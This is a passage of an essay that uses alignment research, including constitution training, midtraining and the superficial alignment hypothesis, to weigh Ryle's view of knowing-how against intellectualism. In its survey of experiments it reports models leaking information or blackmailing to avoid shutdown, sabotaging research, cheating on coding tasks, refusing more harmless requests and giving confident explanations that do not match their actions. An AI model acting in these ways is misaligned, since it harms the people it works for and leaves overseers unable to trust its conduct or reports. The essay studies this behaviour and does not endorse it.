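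That explanation closely resembles Ryle's distinction between truths and procedures. But both formats told the model what its principles were, and neither showed it acting on them in a difficult situation, so the experiment compared two ways of stating principles. The comparison does show that chat data and demonstrations of conduct are different things, since an assistant that answers questions about honesty is practising how to talk about honesty.

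The improvements also lasted through some further training. The researchers took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead throughout. This makes it less likely that the documents produced only a superficial change, but the later rewards favoured the same sort of conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating, and that they don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do.

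The finding that the documents and conversations work best together is the least surprising, and every theory can accommodate it. An intellectualist who requires a practical mode of presentation can say that the documents supplied the propositions and the conversations the practical grasp. A Rylean can compare the documents to the formulas that help novices in logic. Andy Clark, who thought that stated rules direct people's attention to features they have missed, could say that the documents helped the model notice such features in the conversations.

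### Principles as a marking scheme

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared Constitutional AI with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowdworkers judged the models trained with a constitution less harmful than the others at a given level of helpfulness. People sometimes cite this result as evidence that principles work better than examples.

That constitution had fewer than 350 words, according to *Living constitutions* (2026), and the model's task was never to learn it. After the fine-tuning on revised answers, the model wrote pairs of answers, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports. A grading model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a randomly chosen principle, and these choices became the reward for reinforcement learning.

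At this stage, the principles worked like a teacher's marking scheme, which can help pupils improve even if they never see it. The comparison models also received rewards for answers they wrote, but their rewards for harmlessness came from a system trained on human raters' choices. Human raters still judged helpfulness for both groups. The experiment therefore compared two sources of harmlessness rewards, and it is evidence that a list of principles and a capable grading model can replace many human judgements about harm.

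The grading model also had to know how to apply the list. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give, which helps only someone who already has some idea of what such a person would say. He et al. point out that a model told to minimise harm might count only physical injury one time and include hurt feelings the next.

They illustrate the problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. They gave the laws to GPT-4 and asked it to play a robot operating a lift during a deadly epidemic. A couple who seemed not to know about the lockdown wanted to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift for their own safety and let them out only after the researchers told it that some time had passed. Ryle's stupid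 chess player likewise had maxims but could not apply them sensibly. The grading model had acquired most of whatever judgement it used in applying Bai and colleagues' principles before anyone showed it the list.

### Results from other researchers

The closest thing to a replication uses much smaller models. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, had Claude generate about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on the constitution. They also had it generate a control set, by almost the same process, from a handbook about careful work that contained no moral values. They used each set to train small add-ons to a model with about four billion weights. One of their tests, which resembled Anthropic's dilemmas, let the model leak embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid being shut down.

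The add-on trained on the constitution set almost completely eliminated the leaking, and so did a version from which Lowet and Kurzeja had subtracted the effects of the control training. This suggests that the moral content mattered, and it partly answers the worry that any careful writing would have helped as much. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of principles from those of demonstrations, because the constitution set again contained both. The replication also isn't wholly independent, since Lowet was in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. The effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other families of models, and the add-ons made the main model refuse more harmless requests.

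Lowet and Kurzeja also tried putting a summary of the constitution in the model's instructions. This had no significant effect on a set of other misalignment tests, where the trained add-ons produced large improvements. The result seems to support Ryle's view that procedures can only be inculcated, but a summary is much less text than 18,000 documents, and a larger model might have made better use of it. The summary also reduced leaking more than a generic safety instruction did.

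Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested more directly whether reasons help. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, separately on three constitutions that contained the same rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the rest of the rules from a commitment to American interests. The models that were given reasons learned to repeat them. When asked to explain a choice, the model trained on the second constitution cited that constitution, and the model trained on the third cited benefits to America.

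The models' behavior hardly differed. On the same kind of workplace dilemma that Anthropic used, the model given no reasons and the model given assigned rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the one given American reasons did so about as often. All three remained similar after further training that rewarded them for breaking their rules. This is the clearest evidence against the value of giving reasons, but Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so chance could have hidden a difference or created one. The American reasons were also odd, because a model that avoids harm on the grounds that it would be bad for America has not learned what is wrong with blackmailing Kyle. An intellectualist could therefore say that it learned the wrong propositions.

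*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effects of written principles from those of demonstrations. The models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run, according to a charter with seven clauses. The world was fictional, so the charter could not have appeared in their pretraining data. Some models trained on documents about all seven clauses and others on unrelated text. All of them then trained on examples in which the correct choice depended on only five of the clauses.

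The models followed those five clauses fully whether or not they had read about them, so the examples were enough for these clauses. For the other two, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in a large model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. Some of the documents showed an assistant applying these two clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced those documents with an equal amount of pure description, the benefit shrank in both models.

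This favours Ryle's side more than anything in the Anthropic experiments does. An intellectualist can still point out that description helped somewhat. The examples may also have weakened the documents' effect, because a model that sees thousands of choices in which two clauses never matter could reasonably learn to ignore them. Choosing ships by a seven-clause charter is also very different from knowing what to say to a widow. If a model learns even fully codified conduct only weakly from description, one might expect it to learn tact less well. But a model can interpret explanations of tact using everything it has already read about people, and it had no such background for the charter.

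Some evidence also suggests that practice alone can improve behavior in new areas. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and the models also improved in areas they had not been trained on. These figures, too, come from the developer, but they weaken the claim that demonstrations and practice produce only narrow habits unless training also includes principles.

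Other researchers have found that what a model learns from documents can be fragile. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI studied training on documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AIs. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the effects often did not survive later training or carry over to more realistic tests. Jose and Stastny also trained a model on documents that presented cheating on coding tasks as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. They hoped that if the model later learned to cheat, it would not go on to misbehave in other ways. When questioned, the model defended the view that such cheating was acceptable. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models that had not been trained on the documents.

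In another experiment, Baines and colleagues found something similar with far less pressure. They trained a model on the charter documents and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples replaced by ones in which the assistant chose profit over the charter, the figure dropped to 13 per cent.

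In conversation, the second model still recalled the charter's clauses about as well as the first, and its stated preference for following rules over making money was about as strong. It may have known how to choose a ship by the charter all along and learned from the 164 demonstrations that the job was to make money. A Rylean might say instead that the demonstrations overrode millions of words of instruction.

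## Transfer between stating a principle and acting on it

In the last of the charter experiments, a model could still recite clauses that it had mostly stopped following. Other researchers have directly studied this gap between stating a rule and following it, by training a model on one and testing it on the other. For example, a model might read that an assistant answers in German and then have to answer as that assistant, or it might practise following a rule and then have to state it.

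Transfer between stating a principle and acting on it bears more directly on the philosophical question than a comparison of scores does. If knowing how to do something consists in knowing a proposition, someone who learns the proposition by reading should, under the right conditions, be able to act on it. Someone who learns by practice should also come to know the proposition, though perhaps only tacitly.

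### From description to conduct

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German. Another, Aardvark, replies to a country's name with that country's international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their replies. They then gave the model a question and a chatbot's name, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

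After training on 300 copies of each description, accuracy across the seven tasks was at most 6 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the untrained model, and the researchers put the difference down to noise. They then replaced the copies with 300 rewordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none contained an example. Accuracy rose to 17 per cent. In a harder version, the prompt gave only a phrase such as "Latent's AI assistant", so the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately, that Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German. The best model scored 9 per cent.

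The models were much better at recalling descriptions of chatbots than at acting on them. With enough training data, even the smallest models did as well as the largest when asked what a chatbot does. In this they resemble Ryle's stupid chess player, who memorizes the maxims but still plays badly. Some of their failures have more ordinary causes, though. A model can't reply with Zimbabwe's calling code if it never learned the code, and the smaller models did worse at the tasks than the larger ones even when the description was in the prompt.

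An intellectualist can also borrow Berglund and colleagues' analogy for applying a fact to oneself. The actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Like Kaplan's man with the burning trousers, he has the right information but not in the form that would make him act. A model may likewise have information about what Pangolin does without applying it to what it should write next.

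The need for rewordings is harder to interpret. A person needs to be told only once, not 300 times, that Pangolin answers in German. An intellectualist can say that the copies taught the model only a string of words, and that the model needed varied sentences to learn the proposition those sentences shared. A Rylean may reply that so much varied repetition is closer to practice than to being told something.

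Even a much higher score would have given the intellectualist little support. GPT-3 could already write German, so it could learn from the descriptions only when to do so. Similarly, a hotel porter who already speaks German learns only a fact when he is told that the guests in room 12 prefer it. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were familiar from pretraining and that new tasks would be a tougher test. In an equivalent experiment on moral behavior, a model that already knows how to be tactful would learn from a constitution that its developer wants tact.

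Comparisons closer to moral conduct have other problems. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tests whether training on documents about compassion for animals generalises better than training on example answers that show it. But one model was trained on about 5.12 million relevant tokens of documents and the other on about 0.19 million tokens of example answers, so any advantage for documents could come from the amount of text. Constitutions also have to include prohibitions, and Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models learned imperfectly from documents that contained negations.

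### How descriptions affect later practice

A description may be more useful to a learner who goes on to practise. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models to write film reviews. A review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for being in German, but the prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Models that had never read about Pangolin wrote increasingly cheerful reviews and never discovered the larger reward. Those that had read about Pangolin discovered it quickly, and after 500 training steps they wrote in German 88 per cent of the time.

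Afterwards, these models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The description had led to their first German answers, but once answering in German became a habit, it was no longer limited to the chatbot described.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a related effect in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They invented a chatbot called Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They trained one copy of the model on hundreds of questions and answers describing Axolotl and two other chatbots, and left a second copy as it was. They then trained both copies on example answers in seven rounds, increasing the share of words that began with a vowel each round. About half of the first copy's words began with a vowel after four rounds, a level the second copy reached after seven.

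This result concerns a single behaviour, and a smaller version of GPT-4o showed no such benefit. The descriptions also made the model's answers shorter, which may have affected the result. If the effect is real, it fits both Ryle's remarks about formulas and novices in logic and the intellectualist view that the reader already had the right proposition and needed practice to grasp it practically. Baines and colleagues mention a similar finding about conduct from a 2026 study, in which documents about a developer's specification changed how models generalised from later examples.

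One result is awkward for the intellectualist. After the second round of practice, GPT-4o got better at behaving like Axolotl but generally became less likely to call itself Axolotl or describe what it was doing. From the sixth round on, it called itself Axolotl less often than before practice began. The vowel rule can't explain this, because every word in "I am Axolotl" begins with a vowel. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting its earlier training. In that case, its performance kept improving while it lost the description that had helped it at first. An intellectualist can answer that the model, like the punch-drunk boxer, lost only the ability to state what it knew.

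### From conduct to description

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran the test in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". No training document said which city this was, and the nearest known city in the data was at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city the name stood for, the trained models gave the correct answer, such as Paris, 56 per cent of the time on average. They also often picked out a food that people eat there.

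In a second task, the models learned to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions, each with a meaningless name. One function might turn 19 into 6 and 30 into 10. The models had never seen any of these functions defined under its new name, but they could correctly define most of the simple ones, in this case as "divide by three and round down". They did less well on more complicated functions. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, though GPT-4 showed it more strongly than GPT-3.5. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that a model can do the same for its own conduct. Imran and colleagues reported that their models could describe a behaviour they had been fine-tuned to display.

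An intellectualist may claim these results as proof that the model's performance depends on knowledge of a proposition. After practising, the model could state the rule for what it had practised, and it can't have copied the rule from its fine-tuning data because the rule wasn't stated there. The simplest explanation seems to be that the model learned the proposition through practice, and that this knowledge underlies both its correct outputs and its correct definition. This resembles Fodor's explanation, except that his shoe-tier couldn't state the instructions.

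A Rylean will say that describing a performance is another skill, as giving good advice is. GPT-3.5 had processed a great deal of computer code in pretraining, which gave it practice in matching functions to definitions. A mathematician who watched the function turn 19 into 6 and 30 into 10 could also define it, but that wouldn't show that her definition had been producing the numbers.

The Rylean can point to another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, in which each model was trained on two unnamed functions. The models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly. When asked to choose the two functions from a list, they did poorly, though better than chance. So a model can perform a task very well and still be bad at identifying the rule it follows. An intellectualist can call the missing knowledge tacit, but anyone who counts correct statements as evidence that a model knows a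 proposition should count failures as at least some evidence that it doesn't.

Self-description also seems to improve with training, as a skill would. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They did this better than other models trained on the same data about them. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This counts against the comparison with the mathematician, since the model apparently had some access to itself that an observer lacked. However, these experiments changed the behaviour and looked for an effect on the description. Showing that a proposition guides the behaviour would require changing the proposition and seeing whether the behaviour followed.

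Imran and colleagues also tested whether a model can connect a description to the conduct it fits. They used a GPT-4o trained on descriptions of the three chatbots but not on examples of their behaviour. When given a conversation in which it appeared to have been answering in German, the model gave its name as Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent without the conversation. It did not identify the other two chatbots in this way, even though one of them just answers every question with the wrong choice of "yes" or "no". Having a description and recognising that something fits it are therefore different achievements, and Ryle's stupid chess player lacked the second.

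### Learning to apply principles

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, tried to teach models to act on whatever principles they are given. They collected 125 principles that people had proposed for AI systems, such as giving friendly answers or presenting information in an age-appropriate way. For each training question, they gave the model a random selection of these principles, so it could not do well by learning one fixed list.

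In the first phase of training, the model learned from examples to draft an answer, check it against the principles and decide whether to revise it. If it chose to revise, it wrote a critique and then a new answer. A larger model, GPT-4.1, had written the checks, critiques and revisions in these examples. In the second phase, which used reinforcement learning, a judging model rewarded revisions that fitted the principles better than the draft did. It also rewarded drafts that were better than the original model's answers, so that the model had no incentive to write a bad draft and then improve it.

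Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They tested the models on 16 principles kept out of the training, and then on principles for finance and medicine. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged which of two answers fitted the principles better. The table shows how often it preferred the trained models' answers, from the lowest of the five models to the highest.

| Principles tested | Against the untrained model with the same principles in its prompt | Against the untrained model with prompts to check, criticise and revise as well |
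|---|---|---|
| 16 kept out of training | 82.5–94.7% | 66.8–86.9% |
| Finance | 51.5–82.4% | 57.2–80.2% |
| Medicine | 63.0–90.5% | 59.9–86.3% |

The researchers also hired 162 people to judge a sample of the answers. The majority chose the trained model's answer in about 85 per cent of comparisons, and Claude chose it in about 91 per cent. Claude may therefore be slightly biased towards the trained models, but not by enough to explain the main result.

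In the first column, both models are given the same principles, so having the principles can't explain the difference between them. Bell and colleagues also used Constitutional AI to train one model on a fixed list of principles. It lost about 77 per cent of comparisons on the unseen principles, even with those principles in its prompt, so learning to satisfy one list did not give it the general ability.

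The second column is more relevant to Ryle's regress because there the untrained model also had instructions for applying the principles, and it still usually lost. Ryle would expect this, since an instruction for applying maxims is another maxim. The trained models acquired something that looks much like the extra knowing-how he thought a person needs to use a rule intelligently. They acquired it through practice and correction, and it carried over to rules they had not practised.

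Differences in how often the models revised their drafts complicate this comparison. The trained models revised more than 90 per cent of the time, but one untrained model did so only 21 per cent of the time. When Bell and colleagues counted only cases where both models revised, the trained models won between 55 and 83 per cent of the time, and for two of the five the lead could have been due to chance. An extra instruction such as "nearly always revise" might therefore have closed part of the gap, and an intellectualist could attribute that part to a proposition the untrained models lacked.

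Stanley and Williamson have a more general reply, because they treat skill as a disposition to know. A trained model writes down what a principle requires of a particular draft and then revises the draft. Stanley and Williamson could say that the model has become better at arriving at such propositions, and that the regress never starts because one doesn't have to consult a disposition. This is a reasonable description of the training, but Ryle also thought that intelligence in action was a matter of dispositions. The description also assumes that the written critique guides the final answer. Bell and colleagues warn that they can't rule out final answers that are unfaithful to the reasoning written before them.

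The experiment also does not show that the models learned to apply *any* principle. The 16 unseen principles came from the same collection as the other 125, and the advantage was mostly smaller in finance, where one trained model showed no clear improvement over having the principles in its prompt. The models could already apply principles to some extent before training, so the experiment did not show a learner acquiring this ability from scratch.

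When Bell and colleagues supplied deliberately harmful principles, the trained models gave harmful help in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. This is some evidence of moral competence. Someone who applied cruel rules as readily as kind ones would be good at following instructions, but we would not say that they knew how to act well.

### When explanation and success come apart

In the published examples, a Reflect-Reasoning model explains what was wrong with its draft and then writes a better one, so explanation and improvement seem to go together. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured the two separately in a pair of engineering tasks. In each round, a model proposed a change, explained why it should work, and then received the results.

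The first task was to make programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler translates them for the processor. The model had only indirect measurements of what the processor was doing. Its changes improved performance 72 per cent of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41 per cent of the time. In one case, it proposed a change meant to reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program ran about 1 per cent faster, but the number of these failures hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from something else.

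The second task was to choose settings for training a neural network. The model had direct information about how the training was going, and the pattern was reversed. Its explanations matched the measurements 90 per cent of the time, but its changes helped only 60 per cent of the time. In one case, it correctly identified an earlier change as the cause of unstable training, but its fix made the network's error about 50 per cent worse.

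Chacón Sartori describes the first pattern as knowing-how without knowing-that and the second as knowing-that without knowing-how, but also says that the finding "does not resolve the Ryle debate". That seems right. Intellectualists hold that a model knows how to make a program faster only if it knows, of some way, that it is a way to make the program faster. The model need not know *why* it works, just as most people know how to turn on a light but couldn't explain well what happens in the wire. The first pattern is therefore compatible with intellectualism, as long as the model knew that its change would help.

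The second pattern doesn't show the reverse either. Someone can know why a car won't start without knowing any way to start it. That person doesn't know the proposition that an intellectualist says knowing how requires. A challenge to intellectualism would require a model that knew that a certain change was a way to fix the problem, grasped this practically, and still did not know how to fix it.

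The percentages are also uncertain. Chacón Sartori estimates that the scores for explanations could be off by 10 to 15 points, partly because a measurement can move in the predicted direction by coincidence. The two tasks also differ in many ways besides how much the model could see. The 72 per cent success rate needs to be compared with how often a random change would help.

The more useful part of the paper concerns the basing relation. A student who guesses the right answer doesn't know it by means of a proof, even if she can also recite a sound one. Chacón Sartori argues that a model can similarly produce a good action and a good explanation without acting *because of* what the explanation says. If so, counting how often the two occur together is not enough to show that the action is based on the explanation. The same doubt applies to the definitions that Treutlein and colleagues collected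 and to the critiques in Reflect-Reasoning.

People show similar separations, but with some differences. H.M. in mirror tracing and, among healthy people, the experienced clinician whose diagnoses are better than her explanations both have a skill but little or no account of it. The model in the compiler task produced a full and confident account that was often wrong, which is more like confabulation. Some patients with brain damage sincerely give false explanations of what they have done, and Chacón Sartori cites a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that healthy people also invent plausible reasons for their preferences. The second task also differs from the human case. A doctor who recognises a disease she can't treat usually knows that she can't, and refers the patient to someone else. According to Chacón Sartori, the model proposed its remedies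 with the same confidence whether or not they were likely to work.

This difference affects how much weight to give a model's own account of its conduct. If the older nurse says she doesn't know how she noticed the woman looking at the door, we have some reason to think that no rule she could state was guiding her. A model asked the same question will usually give a rule, and we can find out whether it follows that rule only by testing it in cases where another rule would give a different result.

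## What the model already knew before the experiment

A model that states a rule for what it has been doing may have learned both the rule and the conduct long before the experiment. Both copies in the proposed test have already been pretrained on text full of moral argument and descriptions of conduct, so fine-tuning may only make each copy more likely to use a competence it already had.

Suppose the constitution-trained model gives the manager good advice after training on a few pages about breaking bad news. An intellectualist would want to attribute the good advice to the propositions in those pages. But the instruction to let people set the pace helps only a reader who can tell when someone wants to stop talking, and the model may already have acquired that ability from conversations in thousands of novels. If so, the text worked because of earlier practice, as Ryle would expect.

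The opposite result is open to the same doubt. If a model becomes tactful after only fifty demonstrations, it may have already learned the relevant principle, and the reasons for it, from etiquette manuals and advice columns, so an anti-intellectualist can't be sure that the practice deserves the credit. Similarly, an experienced nurse who moves to a new hospital could learn its way of talking to families from a page of guidelines or from a morning with a colleague. Whichever worked better, the result wouldn't show how nurses first learn tact.

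What a learner takes from examples depends heavily on what it already knows, because many principles fit the same examples. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes an attempt to infer, from people's choices between pairs of answers, a list of principles that would predict those choices. One language model produced a list about showing understanding and staying in character. Another produced a list about inviting people to say more and giving practical advice. The first list predicted 65.7 per cent of new choices and the second 66.0 per cent. The researchers picked these two lists because their scores matched, so the example shows that different lists can predict choices about equally well, but not how often this happens. If a model trained on people's choices learns only one of two principles that fit those choices equally well, something other than the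 choices must explain why, and pretraining is the obvious candidate.

### A thousand examples

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning draws out existing abilities comes from *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion weights, on just 1,000 questions and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Human judges found the fine-tuned model's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, in 43 per cent of comparisons. It also did better than a copy of LLaMA they had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from an earlier project.

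Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain this. It says that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. Perhaps the best support is that the model could hold a longer conversation even though each of the 1,000 examples had only one question and one answer. Adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at this, but 30 seem too few to teach a model to converse, so it probably learned how in pretraining.

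Only 13 of the examples concerned anything like moral conduct. In these, the researchers refused all or part of a harmful request and explained why. After fine-tuning, the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 made with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit, which suggests that the examples had not brought out the ability to notice what someone is really asking for. Finding out what the 13 examples contributed would require the score of the same model fine-tuned without them.

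*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on the hypothesis. In 2024, Lin and colleagues got a pretrained model to follow instructions by giving it a carefully designed prompt, without changing any weights. This is stronger evidence than LIMA that the pretrained model already had the ability. But critics found that on many tasks a model keeps improving over a lot of further training, which would be surprising if it only had to learn a format.

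Part of the disagreement was about what "already there" means. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it by the length of computer programs:

> C(T) = the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on task T
>
> C(T given M) = the length of the shortest such program that can also use the weights of model M
>
> The information M contains about T = C(T) − C(T given M)

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program that translates well is 500 megabytes long, but a program that can use a certain model needs only 0.15 megabytes. Then the model contains 499.85 megabytes of information about translating. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. The shortest possible program is no longer than the ones they found. The programs could contain compressed training examples, a small set of changes to the weights, or a prompt.

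The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of them, a 151-kilobyte program, about the size of 25,000 words of plain text, was enough for strong performance. However, models that had only been pretrained often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while models trained further reached the same scores with far shorter programs. This confirms that pretraining makes the performance possible, but it also suggests that the original hypothesis understated the contribution of later training.

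By this measure, a constitution and a set of demonstrations are both short programs, and an experiment that compares them tests which is better at drawing out what the model already contains. Information in this sense also favors neither philosophical view, since a gigabyte of it could be knowledge of propositions, skill, or neither.

None of these tasks was moral, though *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) comes a little closer. The researchers isolated the more superficial part of what models had learned after pretraining and added only that part to the pretrained models. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but not for mathematics or for answering factual questions truthfully. If good conduct is like safety in this respect, the confound is worse for moral experiments than for most others. But avoiding toxic language is a small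 part of moral competence, and other parts, such as comforting a widow, may require more than superficial knowledge, as mathematics did.

### One principle for humanity

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe a case where a short text had a large effect. They wanted to discourage five traits in chatbots, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. They gave a pretrained model a question, two answers and a principle, and had it choose the better answer. They then used many of these choices to train a grading model.

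The researchers wrote four principles about each trait for one grading model. For another, they used nine versions of a single idea, that an AI should do what is best for humanity. In one comparison, only the principles differed, and the questions and answers were the same. The grading model based on the general idea did nearly as well on some of the traits. It did worst on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher a little under 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because that trait has less to do with the good of humanity. The researchers also trained a chatbot using the general idea and human judgements of helpfulness. Crowdworkers found it almost as harmless as one trained with a longer list of principles about harm.

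Nobody had told the pretrained model what is best for humanity. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that this is potentially a huge problem. They write that their approach leaves the interpretation to the AI, and that it presumably depends in some complex way on the pretraining data. The model also saw some worked examples of the choosing task each time, so the principle was not quite its only guidance.

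*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model's training data to the precedent a judge relies on. Judges interpret a vague rule by looking at how earlier courts applied it, and those cases make its meaning more definite. By this analogy, "do what is best for humanity" is like a vague clause with centuries of case law behind it. An intellectualist can point to the principles stated in that case law, and a Rylean to the examples of people applying them, but neither can say that the clause itself taught the judge how to decide cases.

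More recent results fit this explanation. *MedConstBench* (2026) scored ten models on four principles of medical ethics under four different constitutions. On one set of dilemmas, the models' average score for beneficence (acting for the patient's good) was already 1.89, near the maximum, and the constitutions barely changed it. Scores for justice and respect for autonomy started lower and changed the most. We would expect this pattern if earlier training had already taught beneficence, but it is only weak evidence of that, because a score near the maximum can't rise much whatever the cause.

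### Predicting how training spreads

If fine-tuning works on values already organised within a model, someone who examined the model beforehand should be able to predict some of the effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four base models on 49 of them, one value per copy. They then measured how much training on one value changed a model's behaviour on the others, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

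Each model had a score between 0 and 1 for how well it acted on a value. If a was the score before training and b the score after it, they measured the effect as follows:

> Effect = (b − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose or stayed the same
>
> Effect = (b − a) / a if the score fell

For example, suppose training on honesty raises a model's score for consideration from 0.6 to 0.8. The increase closes half the gap between 0.6 and the maximum of 1, so the effect is 0.5. If the score falls to 0.3 instead, the model has lost half its original score, so the effect is −0.5.

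The researchers tried to predict these effects from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One method represented each value by the difference between the model's average activations for answers that supported it and for answers that opposed it. Two values counted as similar if their differences pointed in similar directions. The best predictions from activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects. A perfect match would be 1, though predictions of this type could reach only about 0.89. Predictions based on the similarity of the values' written descriptions had a correlation of 0.05.

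This is direct evidence that what a model learns from fine-tuning on one value depends partly on how it already relates that value to others. It doesn't show that the model already had the competence, because people's existing concepts also affect how they learn things that are new to them. A correlation of 0.45 also leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The failure of the descriptions does not clearly support the Rylean. The researchers used a separate, smaller model to compare the descriptions, so the figure of 0.05 doesn't measure how well the trained models understood them. The same smaller model predicted much better when it compared sample answers instead, so the answers contained relevant information that the descriptions lacked. That is unsurprising, since each description was only about 10 to 25 words long, and an intellectualist could reasonably ask for longer ones.

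Liu and colleagues also found that the four base models related the values to each other in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84. Repeating an experiment on another developer's model may therefore not remove the confound. If the models learned similar things from similar kinds of text, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent learners.

### The name of the AI

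Kutasov and colleagues, who reduced blackmail in Claude models by training them on reasons and advice, found a simpler sign of what remained from pretraining. In one of their stories, an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research, and they changed only the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

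The researchers attribute this to how the model predicts AI characters will behave. Most of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats with an assistant called Claude. When a prompt instead places it in a dramatic story with tools and secrets, the model may treat the prompt as fiction and continue it the way such fiction usually goes. Many of the stories in its pretraining data were science fiction in which AIs behave badly. Stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, which supports this explanation, but the researchers are unsure which features of those stories mattered, and any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

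Changing the name presumably didn't remove any moral principle the model knew or any skill it had. It affected whether the model used them, much as a doctor who chooses to be cruel may still know how to be gentle. If fine-tuning mainly determines which character a model plays, a difference between the two copies in the proposed test might show only that one sort of text was better at evoking the right character. The name's effect isn't entirely due to pretraining, though, since safety training made "Claude" a well-behaved character.

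Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference. Such a model can know a good deal about a character's principles without consistently taking them as its own, much as Brad Pitt could read about his medicine without realizing that it is his.

### Knowledge that people don't write down

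All this assumes that pretraining text contains what a skilled person knows. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, doubt that it does. They discuss a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge they had built up by talking within a closed group of experts. Language models learn from what people write, so Collins and Thorne argue that models don't have access to such knowledge, at least until someone writes it down.

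Collins and Thorne use a puzzle to show how much models depend on what people have written. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant is more likely to win by switching to the remaining door. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a deliberately "dumb" version of the puzzle devised by Colin Fraser. About a year later, models could solve it. Collins and Thorne attribute this to changes in what people had written, or to corrections by developers, rather than to better reasoning. On a new version that the two researchers invented, a panel of models gave starkly different answers from a panel of people. The researchers expect models to catch up on this version too, for the same reason.

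The later success doesn't show which explanation is right, since better reasoning would also have produced it. But their point about familiar answers matters for moral tests. They describe cases in which a well-known answer is so dominant that a model repeats it even after a small change has made it absurd. In the puzzle, for instance, switching is bad advice if the doors are made of glass and the contestant is already standing in front of the prize. A test can be unlike everything in the fine-tuning data and still resemble something in pretraining closely enough for a model to pass by repeating a memorised answer.

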